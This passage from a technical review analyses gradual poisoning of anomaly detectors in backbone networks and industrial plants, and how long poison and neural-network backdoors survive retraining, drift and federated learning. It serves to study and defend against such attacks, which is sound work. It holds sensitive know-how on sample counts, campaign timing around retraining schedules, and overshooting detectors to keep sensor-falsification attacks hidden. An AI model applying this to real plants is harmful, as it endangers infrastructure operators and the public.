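A longer campaign is therefore more likely to be discovered only if the attacker already moves more slowly than the safest rate. An attacker moving faster than that reduces the risk by slowing down. This result assumes that the second term grows faster than the step. If the risk were only proportional to the step, the attacker would have no reason to slow down.

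Rubinstein and colleagues' rejection rates provide limited evidence about the second term, at least for the detector. The detector rejected about the same share of chaff at 1%, 2% and 5% growth, so an attacker worried only about the detector would gain little by going slower than 5%, and would need many more weeks. The simulation included no people or other monitors, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed the difference.

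### A detector that is harder to turn

Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that simply keeping more principal components did not protect the detector, although it is an obvious response, since a flood has to fit within the normal directions to escape detection. Their 2009 defence, ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector chooses those directions.

PCA measures spread by variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the last reading becomes 60, the standard deviation rises to 22.6, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. An attacker must control half the data to move the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far.

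An algorithm called PCA-GRID searches for the directions in which this robust measure of spread is largest, because they can't be computed both exactly and efficiently, as they can in ordinary PCA. ANTIDOTE also replaces the alert threshold. The original threshold assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, but Rubinstein and colleagues found more large residuals than that distribution predicts. They instead fit a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large residuals, and use medians to fit it so that a few poisoned measurements cannot shift the threshold much.

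In Nelson's one-week tests, ANTIDOTE roughly halved the attacker's success at any given amount of chaff. It did very slightly worse than ordinary PCA on clean data but was already better at 5% extra traffic. The all-knowing attacker went from most successful against PCA to least successful against ANTIDOTE, because its chaff was optimised for PCA. Randomly timed chaff remained about as effective as it had been against PCA. It shifts roughly half the measurements by a constant amount, creating two clusters of similar size, so a robust method has no clear majority to follow.

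Nelson did not design an attack specifically against ANTIDOTE in these tests, so the halving may overstate how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it.

The difference between ANTIDOTE and PCA was larger over several weeks. With 5% or 15% growth, the attacker's success against ANTIDOTE peaked after a few weeks and then declined, because ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of the chaff and was soon rejecting most of it. With 1% or 2% growth, success kept rising gradually but seemed to level off eventually. ANTIDOTE's baseline rejection rate was about 10%, compared with about 5% for PCA.

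This changes how much the attacker gains from more time. Against PCA, another week of growing chaff makes the flood easier to hide. Against ANTIDOTE, an attacker who increases the chaff quickly loses some of the earlier gains by waiting too long, and one who increases it slowly seems to approach a limit, as in the centroid model with mixed traffic. However, this limit is inferred from curves on stable artificial traffic, and Nelson does not prove that it exists.

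### The same weakness in network coordinates

A second group also used small changes that the target accepted, but attacked a different kind of system, a network coordinate system. This gives every computer in a network a position in an imaginary space, so that the distance between two positions predicts the delay between the computers. Programs can then estimate delays between computers that have never contacted each other. The file-sharing client Azureus, later called Vuze, used such a system.

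The positions depend on what other computers report, so false reports can distort them. Earlier researchers had proposed filters that discard outlying reports. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012, first presented in 2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues defeated these filters with false reports small enough to pass. In their experiments, the gradual attack disrupted the system more than the known attacks the filters were meant to stop. They concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure a network coordinate system.

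Here the accumulated error is itself the damage, so the attacker has no final attack to time. The backbone attacker, by contrast, wants one later flood to pass unnoticed while the network otherwise runs normally. In both cases, a filter judges each new input by a standard that earlier inputs helped to set. ANTIDOTE did better than the coordinate filters, but it too rejected outliers, and the attackers who still gained ground against it week after week were the slow ones.

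## The industrial experiments: how much poison is needed, and how the plant reacts

The attacker on a backbone network could only add traffic, but an attacker who falsifies a sensor in a plant also disturbs the physical process. Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University, with several co-authors, have published the main experiments on poisoning the detectors in such plants. In their first paper, the detector resisted poisoning. Ten months later, a second paper reported that poisoning succeeded for most of the attacks they tried.

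### Two setups, two results

In February 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten attacks from the SWaT water-treatment recording, each of which falsifies a sensor, and tried to make an autoencoder accept them. They scaled the readings so that normal values ran from 0 to 1, but many of the attacks lie far outside that range. In attack 32, for example, the false level of one tank reaches 1.814.

Poisoning never got the detector to accept any of the ten attacks at full size, so the researchers tried smaller versions. Six attacks still failed at a magnitude of 0.25, the smallest reported. Three succeeded with one or two poisoning samples, at between a third and roughly two thirds of their original size. Attack 31 needed no poison, because the detector already missed it at less than half its original size.

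They then changed the detector, modelling four signals instead of two for the three poisoned attacks and halving the alert threshold for attack 31. After that, all four attacks failed even at 0.25. The abstract claims that the detector is resilient to all ten attacks. This is true for the full-size attacks, but for the smaller ones it is true only after these changes.

The conference version by Kravchik and colleagues, from December 2020, used a different setup, and the 2022 journal version kept it.

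| | February 2020 | December 2020 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT attacks | Ten, on level, flow and pressure sensors | Seven, on tank levels only |
| Attack data | Recorded during the attacks | Normal recordings, altered to imitate the attacks |
| Size of the attacks | Often far outside the normal range | 0.83 or 1.0 times the width of the normal range |
| Signals in the model | Two, later four | Three or four |
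| Readings per sequence | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Error at the end of initial training | Below 0.01 | About 0.001, with no false alarms |
| Retraining | Recent training data plus poison | The same, restarting from the original model |

Under the new setup, no amount of poison could have hidden the recorded version of attack 32. If both papers scaled the sensor the same way, a level of 1.814 on the old scale becomes 1.314 on the new one, which is shifted down by 0.5. The detector's output cannot exceed 1, so the residual is at least 0.314, well above the threshold of 0.2. The version that Kravchik and colleagues hid was smaller, although it still shifted the reading by the full width of its normal range.

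The imitated attacks may also be easier to hide because they altered only one sensor, and the signals around it presumably behaved normally. In the original recording, the plant had reacted to the false level, so other signals could look unusual too. Kravchik and colleagues imitated the attacks because they did not know the true readings behind the recorded false ones, and their attempts to reconstruct them were imprecise.

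The number of signals does not explain the reversal. In February, moving to four signals stopped attacks 33 and 36 even at 0.25. The later detector modelled the same four signals (the tank's level, its inflow, a valve and a pump), yet with the shortest sequences a single sample hid either attack at a magnitude of 1.0.

Nobody has changed the features in the table one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is still unknown. The later papers do not cite *Can't Boil This Frog* or discuss why the results differ. Both results may well be right, because they concern different attacks.

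### What counts as a success

In the 2022 paper, Kravchik and colleagues let the attacker falsify one sensor's readings. The poisoning succeeds if the detector raises no alert on the planned attack, the poisoning samples or separate normal data. They search for suitable samples with two methods, back-gradient optimisation and interpolation, which is simpler and takes less computing.

A poisoning sample lasts much longer than the attack it prepares for. The detector processes overlapping sequences, so a change to one reading affects its output for several sequences. The sample also has to follow the signal's natural cycle to avoid an alert. In the tests on artificial signals, the attack lasted 40 time steps and each sample lasted 1,000, or two full cycles. The original training set was ten times as long as one sample.

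### Artificial signals

The artificial sine waves normally measured 1 from lowest to highest point. An attack that raises the reading at the bottom of the wave can stay within the normal range, but raising it at the top takes it out of that range immediately.

At the bottom, back-gradient optimisation hid attacks of up to 0.9 at every sequence length except the shortest, using between 12 and 85 samples. At the top, the limit on the detector's output ruled out attacks above 0.5, and only interpolation with the shortest sequences reached 0.5. Hiding an attack of 0.4 at the top took 123 samples, the most of any successful poisoning and more than twelve times the size of the training set.

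Kravchik and colleagues list the largest attack that each method achieved in each setting. In 13 of these 18 cases, the attacker needed more poison than there was data in the training set. Smaller attacks generally needed less.

The number of poisoning samples needed fell slightly for the very largest attacks at the bottom of the wave. Kravchik and colleagues suggest this is because a reading pushed from the bottom almost to the top starts to resemble the normal signal again. Unlike with the centroid detector, effort does not always grow with distance here, so one can't safely extrapolate from a few small attacks to a large one.

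### Three water systems

For more realistic data, Kravchik and colleagues added two sources to SWaT. BATADAL is a simulated water distribution network with several tanks and nine PLCs. WADI is a physical, scaled-down distribution network in which large tanks supply smaller consumer tanks. In each case they modelled only three or four signals near the falsified sensor.

Each method's published count is an average over repeated runs. The table gives the lower of the two methods' averages for each sequence length, which is the number of consecutive readings the autoencoder reconstructs at once.

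| Attack | Intended effect | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT 3* | Tank runs too low | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| SWaT 7 | Tank runs too low | 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| SWaT 16* | Tank overflows | 1 | failed | failed | failed |
| SWaT 31* | Tank overflows | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| SWaT 32 | Tank runs too low | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| SWaT 33 | Tank runs too low | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
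| SWaT 36 | Tank overflows | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| BATADAL 9 and 12 | Tank overflows | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| WADI 2 | Too much chemical dosing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |

The asterisks mark tests with an alert threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2. At 0.2, attacks 3 and 16 needed only one or two samples at any sequence length. Both change the false reading gradually, so their residuals were low before any poisoning. All the complete failures in the table occurred at the stricter threshold of 0.1, as did the only attack that needed more than ten samples at every length.

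The paper's general conclusion that the poison often exceeded the training data describes the artificial signals well but the water systems poorly. Of the 33 successful combinations in the table, 20 needed at most five samples and 26 needed at most ten. With the shortest sequences, one sample was enough in eight of the nine rows.

For the water systems, the amount of poison cannot be compared directly with the amount of training data, because Kravchik and colleagues do not state how many samples' worth of data they used for retraining there. If they used ten, as in the artificial tests, the poison exceeded the training data in only seven of the 33 successes. The detectors' supposed inherent robustness depends heavily on how they are set up. Longer sequences and lower thresholds both make poisoning harder, and the paper recommends both as countermeasures.

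### A count also depends on the search

A published count of poison samples is only an upper bound on the number needed, because fewer might also have worked. In the WADI test with the shortest sequences, back-gradient optimisation succeeded with 135 samples and interpolation with one. The detector and the attack were the same, so the difference came from the search method, not the detector's resistance.

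The same thing happened with recorded signals from a simulated chemical plant, which Kravchik and colleagues altered in the same way as the water data. For one attack on the shortest sequences, back-gradient optimisation needed 36 samples to hide the smallest shift and 11 to hide one ten times as large. Interpolation needed one to three. Kravchik and colleagues attribute the difficulty with back-gradient optimisation to abrupt changes in the signals, which make the gradients (the slopes that guide its search) very noisy.

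Failures are uncertain for the same reason. In WADI with sequences of 30 readings, interpolation failed but back-gradient optimisation succeeded with 32 samples. A better search might reduce the high counts and turn some failures into successes. Any argument that poisoning takes too long depends on the best attack tried so far, and these were the first two methods for this kind of detector.

### Poison made for another detector

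All these counts assume the attacker has an exact copy of the detector. Kravchik and colleagues also used artificial signals to test what happens when the copy is wrong.

They first changed only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights during training. According to their text, the poison worked on the attacker's copy in 32 of 60 settings, and carried over in 13 cases (40%) to one alternative optimiser and in nine (28%) to another. But their printed grid of results has only 30 settings and 16 successes. By that count, 13 of 16 carried over to the first alternative (81%) and nine of 16 to the second (56%), twice the rates in the text.

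A wrong sequence length in the attacker's copy mattered mainly when it was too long. Among attacks that had worked on the copy, poison made for shorter sequences also worked on detectors with longer ones in 18 of 20 combinations, while poison made for longer sequences worked on detectors with shorter ones in only three of 16. All these tests used a modest attack of 0.4, within the normal range.

When the plant used a convolutional network, a different type from the attacker's autoencoder, the poison failed in all 70 settings. Back-gradient poison still lowered the residual on the planned attack by about as much as it did in the autoencoder, but the attack raised an alert. Kravchik and colleagues did not test whether more poison of the same kind would have prevented the alert.

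The tests of sequence length probably overstate the attacker's chances. Kravchik and colleagues added all the samples to the training set at once, without checking whether the plant's detector would have raised an alert on any of them. In a working plant, one alert could exclude a sample from the training set and warn the operators. A convolutional detector whose design the attacker doesn't know would be a serious obstacle, at least for these two methods.

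### A plant whose controllers react

Falsifying one reading in recorded data leaves the other readings unchanged, but in a running plant the controllers respond to the false reading and alter other signals that the detector monitors. To include this effect, Kravchik and colleagues used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has been a benchmark in control engineering since the 1990s. It has 41 measurements and 12 variables that controllers can adjust, and it shuts down when certain pressures, temperatures or levels leave their safe limits.

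The attacker wants to falsify a sensor and force a shutdown in a different part of the plant, but only after the tampering has ended. Such an attack is hard to find because the controllers cope with small and medium disturbances, and large ones trigger the safety system immediately. After an extensive search, Kravchik and colleagues settled on four attacks, each of which falsifies a single flow sensor for 1.9 to 3 hours. In one attack, liquid builds up in a vessel while the reading is false. When the true reading returns, the controllers release the liquid into the next vessel, which overfills and shuts the plant down.

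The same reactions make poisoning harder. At first, the poison raised alerts because the calculation did not account for how the other signals would respond. Kravchik and colleagues therefore trained one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict whether it would shut down. Both were trained on data from many simulated disturbances. The shutdown data for the first attack alone covered 19,537 cases. F1 scores for the shutdown predictions ranged from 0.75 to 1.

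This preparation doesn't count towards the campaign length, but it could still be the most demanding part of the attack. An attacker without an accurate simulator would have to disturb the plant itself to learn how it reacts, and people might well notice.

With these predictions, interpolation succeeded in all four cases. Kravchik and colleagues did not use back-gradient optimisation on the simulator because its results were too unpredictable. The detector's input was a sequence of 20 readings.

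| Attack | Poisoning samples | Alerts without poison | Alerts with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alerts came after the tampering had ended and just before the shutdown, too late to help an operator. Kravchik and colleagues counted this as a success, although a single alert on the planned attack would have meant failure in the earlier tests. They also ran the detector after the simulation, on recordings of it, so its alerts could not have changed what happened in the plant.

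The low counts suggest that poisoning takes no more samples when the plant reacts than it does on recorded data. The difficulty is that each sample also affects the plant. In one comparison, Kravchik and colleagues ran the process for 63 hours, either undisturbed or with four poisoning samples, and then launched attack 3 at several magnitudes and with fifteen different delays. After poisoning, the plant shut down more often at every magnitude, and smaller magnitudes were enough to cause a shutdown. This may help the attacker during the attack itself, but it also raises the risk that a poisoning sample will shut the plant down early, during the preparation.

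An early shutdown could end the campaign even without a detector alarm, drift or an observant operator. If, for illustration, every sample carried an independent 10% risk of shutdown, four samples would have a 34% chance of causing at least one shutdown, and eleven would have a 69% chance. The real risks would not be equal, because later samples resemble the final attack more closely and probably carry most of the risk.

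Timing also matters because the same disturbance could cause a shutdown in one state of the whole process and not in another. In the example that Kravchik and colleagues plot, the attacker adds five samples and then waits a long time for the shutdown model to predict success. This wait lengthens the campaign but does not appear in the sample count.

### From samples to days and weeks

None of the papers converts its counts into a campaign length. The next table does so by simple arithmetic, assuming that one sample enters the training set at each retraining and that the attack immediately follows the last retraining.

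| Case | Samples | Daily retraining | Weekly retraining | Retraining every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most water attacks, shortest sequences | 1 | 1 day | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Tennessee Eastman attacks 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 days | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Tennessee Eastman attack 2 | 5 | 5 days | 5 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Tennessee Eastman attack 1 | 11 | 11 days | 11 weeks | 44 weeks |
| SWaT attack 31, sequences of 30 | 39 | 39 days | 39 weeks | 3 years |
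| Most expensive artificial attack | 123 | 4 months | 2.4 years | 9.4 years |

The schedule matters as much as the count. Seasonal change and worn equipment have little time to interfere with a four-day campaign, whereas a campaign of several years would have to survive maintenance, new set points and probably the replacement of the detector. The argument that time protects the plant is therefore convincing for the long campaign in the bottom row but weak for the short one in the top row.

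The 63-hour comparison gives a rough lower estimate of how long poisoning would take at the chemical plant. Four samples in 63 hours is about one every 16 hours, so eleven samples would take about a week if the plant retrained after each one. The pace can increase only so far, because each sample includes hours of tampering and a quiet period in which the process recovers. Without that recovery, the next sample could cause a shutdown.

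Kravchik and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know the retraining schedule could estimate the longest plausible interval between retrainings and wait longer than that between samples. If the plant retrains weekly but the attacker allows for four weeks, a campaign of four samples takes at least 16 weeks instead of four, and one of eleven samples takes at least 44 weeks instead of 11. The experiments did not include such delays, during which the plant would retrain several times on clean data, which might undo part of the attacker's progress.

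Fitting several samples into one retraining would shorten the campaign. The tests with mismatched sequence lengths suggest that the network itself may allow this. In those tests, Kravchik and colleagues added all the poison at once, and it usually worked on detectors with longer sequences. If a plant also trained on flagged data, the attacker might need only one retraining, even for an attack that otherwise takes dozens of samples.

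### No drift, and no clean retraining before the attack

The poison had no chance to wear off in any of the experiments. In the formal description of the attack, the training set contains the original data and every poisoning sample so far, so old poison never drops out. Kravchik and colleagues tested the attack on the poisoned detector as soon as the last sample had taken effect.

They did add clean data in one situation, when the poisoned detector began to raise alerts on normal readings. The search then added clean stretches until the alerts stopped. A campaign can therefore survive some clean data between samples. But the paper does not report how often the search did this or how much it set the poisoning back, and the published counts may include the clean stretches because they went into the same set as the poison.

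The chemical plant experiment came closer to testing persistence. After the last poisoned sample, the simulated process ran normally for a long time while the attacker waited. A plant that followed its retraining schedule would have retrained on those clean readings. According to the paper's description, though, the detector was trained on the poisoned part of the recording and then tested on the attack.

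The experiments also lack natural drift, because the later papers built their imitated SWaT attacks from only seven days of normal operation. For the chemical plant, Kravchik and colleagues mixed light disturbances into the initial training data, so normal operation varied more but did not change over the course of a campaign.

Kravchik and Shabtai's selection of attacks removed some of the change that SWaT did contain. They left out five other sensor attacks because the sensors involved behaved differently in the normal and attack recordings, so the detector could model them only poorly. This is understandable in a study of poisoning, since poisoning can do little more to a detector that already fails. But it left ten "relevant" attacks, all on stable sensors. The excluded sensors had evidently changed within the eleven days of recording, and they would have been the most interesting ones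 for studying how change affects poison.

### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the gradual attack on an industrial detector in 2025 or 2026. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisons detectors that learn continuously and runs a drift monitor alongside them, but its data are network traffic from internet-connected devices, so there is no physical process that could react. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study the electricity sector. They plant a backdoor, a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, and report success with 10% of the training data poisoned. That percentage can't be converted directly into a number of retraining intervals.

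The closest later work on SWaT is *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026). They note that researchers have studied poisoning of industrial detectors much less than evasion, and for detectors that retrain online they cite only the two papers by Kravchik and colleagues. They contaminate the training data of eleven detectors before deployment. In two of the experiment's three versions, they insert readings from real attacks and present them as normal, and in the third they add random noise to normal readings. The affected readings amount to between 1% and 10% of the clean training set.

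The inserted attack readings did the most damage, especially to detectors that judge a reading by its distance from its neighbours or by how crowded its surroundings are. Neural detectors were moderately affected, and noise had little effect on any detector. A detector based on PCA stayed relatively stable, although Rubinstein and colleagues had badly damaged one with well-chosen chaff. The difference may be due to the poison, since Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise theirs against any particular detector.

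These amounts are much smaller than in the artificial-signal tests, where the poison reached twelve times the training set, but the two sets of experiments are hard to compare directly. Ozbek and colleagues put finished attacks straight into the training data, as might happen after a labelling error or a break-in at the historian. The detector never screened them, and the attacker did not have to approach the target in steps. They also measured damage by the overall detection score, while Kravchik and colleagues needed one particular attack to pass without an alert. For ten of the eleven detectors, Ozbek and colleagues pooled the readings from the normal and attack files before dividing them into training and test data, so the result does not depend on the order of events.

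## What remains after the attacker stops: forgetting, drift and retraining

An attacker who has finished poisoning a detector may have to wait before exploiting it. In the simulated chemical plant, the planned attack worked only when the process was in a suitable state, and another attacker might wait for a holiday weekend. Meanwhile, the plant keeps retraining the detector, now on clean data, so the attacker can wait only as long as the effect of the poisoning lasts.

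Clean retraining between poisoning samples also limits how far an attacker can shift the detector during the campaign. Suppose each clean retraining leaves 80% of the earlier shift, and an attacker who does not know the schedule adds one sample at every fourth retraining. The three clean retrainings in between leave 51% of the earlier shift. If each sample shifts the detector by g, the total shift levels off at about 2g. The 80% is invented, and Kravchik and colleagues did not measure the real figure.

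### How an average forgets

The centroid detector, which compares new data with the average of its past data, is again simple enough to calculate. Take the fading window of n points first. Once the centre has moved D radii towards the target, each clean point pulls it back by D/n on average. If the displacement is D₀ when the attacker stops, the expected displacement after k clean points is

D₀ × (1 − 1/n)^k

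The recursion that Kloft and Laskov use for mixed traffic gives the same result when the attacker's share is set to zero. Half the displacement disappears after about 0.69n clean points, and 90% after about 2.3n. With n = 1,000, the half-life is 11.5 hours if the detector learns from one averaged reading a minute, and 29 days if it learns from one an hour.

If the detector drops its oldest point instead, the poison leaves in the order it arrived and is gone after n clean points. Recovery starts a little more slowly because the mildest poison arrived first.

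With an infinite window, nothing leaves. If the archive holds N points when the attacker stops, the displacement after k clean points is

D₀ × N/(N + k)

Halving the displacement takes N clean points, and removing 90% of it takes 9N. The table starts from a displacement of two radii in a detector that began with 1,000 points, and assumes that the detector learns from every clean point.

| Clean points since the attacker stopped | Infinite window | Finite window, old data fade | Finite window, oldest point dropped |
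|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| 500 | 1.87 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.57 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 7,389 | 1.00 | below 0.01 | 0 |

The attacker needed 6,389 poisoned points to move the infinite window this far, and the plant then needs 7,389 clean points to undo half of the shift. A memory that is hard to poison is slow to recover, but recovery can also be slow when poisoning was not hard. At a displacement of 0.1, the attacker needs only five more points for the infinite window than for the fading one, yet undoing 90% of the shift takes about 9,900 clean points instead of 2,300.

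The half-life overstates how long the planned attack stays hidden. If the attacker stops as soon as the detector accepts the target, the next few clean points will probably put the target outside again. To keep it accepted for k clean points in a fading window, the attacker has to overshoot, moving the centre by exp(k/n) times the distance the target requires. For a target that needs two radii, with n = 1,000, a margin of 100 clean points costs about 210 poisoned points on top of the original 2,000. A margin of 693 doubles the campaign. (An attack that passes unnoticed may also enter the training data and renew the poison that hid it.)

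A detector may not fully recover if each new point replaces the stored point most similar to it. Clean points will then mostly replace other clean points, while poison far from all of them stays in the window. Kloft and Laskov describe the reverse case, in which an old clean point out of the attacker's reach remains stored forever and slows the attack.

### What drift changes

Kravchik and colleagues expect natural drift to gradually remove the poison. In the averaging model, fresh clean data remove it instead, at the same rate whether or not the plant is drifting. If nobody retrains the detector, all of the poison remains, however much the plant changes.

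Drift does change where the detector ends up. If clean data have moved δ radii towards the target, the displacement settles at δ instead of zero:

δ + (D₀ − δ) × (1 − 1/n)^k

If a target needs a displacement of 2 radii, the attacker stops at 2.2, and n = 1,000, then without drift the detector accepts the target for another 95 clean points. This rises to 125 if the clean data have moved half a radius towards the target, and falls to 77 if they have moved half a radius away. If they move two radii towards the target, the detector keeps accepting it even after all the poison has gone.

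But a plant will rarely drift exactly along the line to the target. When a detector monitors many signals, an arbitrary change is almost entirely sideways to that line, which moves the centre further from the target. In the example, the target starts 0.8 radii from the poisoned centre, so a sideways shift of more than 0.6 radii puts it outside the accepted region even if none of the poison has faded. This supports the claim that drift protects the plant, but only if the planned attack stays the same while normal data move. An attacker who can still watch the plant might choose a different false reading to suit the new conditions.

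### When the detector rejects the data that would heal it

A detector that learns only from data it accepts can stay poisoned after the attack stops. Once poison has moved it far enough, it flags normal data and discards them, so it never learns from them.

Suppose normal data are spread evenly along the line to the target, extending half a radius to either side of the original centre.

| Displacement, in radii | Normal data rejected | Recovery speed, compared with learning from all the data |
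|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | none | 100% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 38% |
| 1.2 | 70% | 21% |
| 1.5 or more | all | 0% |

Lock-in is easy to notice in this model, because recovery slows only when the detector rejects normal data, and every such rejection is a false alarm. A completely stuck detector flags everything, so someone would presumably step in. Restoring an earlier version or admitting the flagged data by hand would end the lock-in. Widening the accepted region would also let the normal data back in, but it would leave the detector more permissive. If an engineer doubles the radius, the centre drifts back to the normal data, and from then on the detector accepts anything within twice the original radius.

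Poison that leaves all normal data accepted causes no such alarms, but clean data then dilute it at full speed. The attackers in the industrial experiments aimed for this kind because their poison had to avoid causing alerts during normal operation. If the detectors they attacked worked like a centroid, the poison would start to fade at the first retraining on clean data.

The reasoning above assumes a detector with one centre. In a detector that stores examples and accepts anything close to any of them, poisoned examples can lie in a region that normal data never reach. They then cause no false alarms, and clean data do not dilute them.

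### Neural networks forget things that clean data never contradict

A backdoor in a neural network seems to be such a case. Clean data do not contain its trigger, the pattern that activates it, so training on clean data never includes the correct label for an input with the trigger.

Many backdoors fade anyway, because the network uses the same weights for many purposes. *Neurotoxin* (2022) illustrates this with a backdoor that depends on a single weight. Clean training may change that weight for reasons unrelated to the trigger, so the chance that the backdoor survives falls with every round.

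In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) counted how many updates a backdoor survives. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs, and poisoned 10% of the training data once. They then fine-tuned each network on a series of clean datasets, continuing each time from its current weights. To imitate drift, they rotated the digits four degrees further at each update or shifted the colours of the photographs. Without updates, 15 steps of this drift reduced accuracy from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

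All three backdoors tested weakened gradually, while accuracy on normal images held steady. Larger drift made the networks forget the backdoors faster. This directly supports the drift claim, although the drift acted through retraining, which had more to change when the new data differed more. Poisoning two or five updates instead of one usually made a backdoor last longer, but not for every backdoor and dataset. Past a certain point, a larger share of poisoned data made the backdoor disappear sooner.

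Using a high learning rate (large training steps) throughout removed the backdoors but cut accuracy on the photographs to 60%. Li and colleagues then raised the learning rate at the start of each update and lowered it before the end. With this change, a single clean update reduced the backdoor's success rate to below half in most cases, and accuracy after 15 updates was still 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs.

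In a centroid detector, moving the average a fraction η of the way towards each new point is the same as using a fading window with n = 1/η, so larger steps mean a shorter memory. By the same reasoning, larger steps should also make the detector quicker to poison.

Li and colleagues also prove that clean fine-tuning eventually removes the poison when the loss, the quantity that training minimises, has a single valley. For a small poisoned share α, the number of steps needed to come within a distance ε of the clean model grows roughly as α/ε. Halving that distance doubles the total number of steps, so the poison's effect fades as slowly as it does with the infinite window. The proof assumes that the data do not drift. A neural network's loss can have many valleys, so the proof does not rule out permanent poisoning.

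A fading backdoor can also be harder to find. Neural Cleanse and TABOR, two programs that search a network for hidden triggers, found all three backdoors in freshly poisoned photograph classifiers. After one clean update, Neural Cleanse missed all three and TABOR found only one. Both programs look for a trigger that works almost every time. Lowering that requirement made the results unreliable, and the programs flagged some clean networks as poisoned.

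Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found similar forgetting in a network that learned a series of image tasks. Three well-known backdoors failed after two or three new tasks, even though the training method was designed to preserve earlier knowledge. They also built two backdoors that lasted, but these require the attacker to tamper with the training code or control the whole training of one task. Someone who can only falsify a sensor cannot do either of these things.

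They also found that retraining changes a network very unevenly. In one test, they compared 200 neurons that were important for the first task with 200 chosen at random. After four more tasks, the important neurons' weights had changed by 0.05 on average, and the random neurons' weights by 0.36. A given number of clean updates therefore does not guarantee that any particular behaviour has gone.

### Backdoors in shared models

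The longest-lasting effects reported come from federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. In each round, the participants train the current model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. The attacker is usually a participant who can alter those changes directly, which gives more power than poisoning data does. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), poisoned data alone could not plant a backdoor in a single round.

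An attacker who also manipulated the submitted changes reached almost 100% success in one round. The success rate then declined gradually, but even a fairly poor backdoor worked for more than 20 further rounds. Later designs lasted much longer. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which the attackers were removed after 400 rounds. Its backdoor held steady for over 1,000 rounds, while older types slowly declined.

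In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied a setup closer to a deployed detector. Four simulated agencies train a model to recognise crimes and accidents in surveillance video, and one of them teaches it to miss such events in dark scenes. After the attack, all four train honestly for up to 919 rounds. Kaur and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings, averaged five runs of each, and recorded how long the share of missed events took to fall below various levels and stay there.

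| Share of events missed in dark scenes | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 40% | 20 rounds | 20 rounds | 23 rounds |
| below 30% | 23 rounds | 36 rounds | 63 rounds |
| below 25% | 53 rounds | 110 rounds | 250 rounds |
| below 20% | 77 rounds | 464 rounds | never, in two cases |

(Twenty rounds is the shortest time the measure can give. The medians are calculated from the published results.)

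The decline seems to slow more than the centroid's steady fading does. If the share were shrinking towards zero by a constant proportion in each period, the fall from 25% to 20% would take only slightly longer than the fall from 30% to 25%. Going by the medians, it took almost five times as long. Part of the backdoor may hardly fade at all. But an unpoisoned model might also miss about a fifth of the events in dark video, and Kaur and colleagues count every miss as a success for the backdoor, so the long tail may be partly ordinary mistakes.

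Their headline claim is that, with one of the two ways of combining the agencies' changes, the intermittent attack stayed above 25% for 336 rounds on average. That figure counts all rounds at or above 25%, whether or not they were consecutive. By the measure in the table, the same runs settled below 25% after 120 rounds on average. The share fluctuated by about six percentage points after the attack, which probably explains much of the difference.

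Darkness occurs naturally, unlike an artificial trigger. The honest agencies probably had correctly labeled dark scenes in their own videos, so training on them could directly counteract the poison. The fast early decline fits this explanation.

### Three ways to retrain

When a plant updates a detector from its current weights, the effect of the poison fades, along with anything else the detector learned that the new data do not reinforce. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes a network intrusion detector that learned new kinds of traffic in four stages. With plain fine-tuning, it forgot nearly everything except the last stage, and its accuracy fell to 0.0052. When every stage included normal traffic, its final accuracy was 0.77, about what it would get by labelling all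 traffic normal. A plant detector that forgets poison from the summer this way may also forget what normal operation looks like in winter.

The usual remedy for forgetting is a replay memory, a sample of old data that goes into every update. With 10% of the earlier traffic in memory, the detector's accuracy recovered to 0.9994. But a replay memory can also preserve old poison. An attacker who could write to it got at least 95% of the marked attacks past the detector in every test with a valid measurement. That attacker renewed the poison after each stage, so the tests do not show how long poison added only once would last.

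Rebuilding from scratch on fresh data removes the inherited weights, along with any backdoor triggered only by inputs that never occur in clean data. The old detector can still influence the new one if it is used to filter the training data. In the lock-in example with a displacement of 1.0, the half of the normal data that the old detector accepts has an average of 0.25, so the first rebuild reduces the displacement to 0.25. The new detector accepts all normal data, and the second rebuild reduces the displacement to zero. If the displacement starts at 1.5 or more, the old detector rejects all the normal data, and the plant has no data to rebuild from.

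Even without that problem, the plant has to wait for enough fresh data. Zizzo and colleagues used two hours of it and got a clearly weaker detector.

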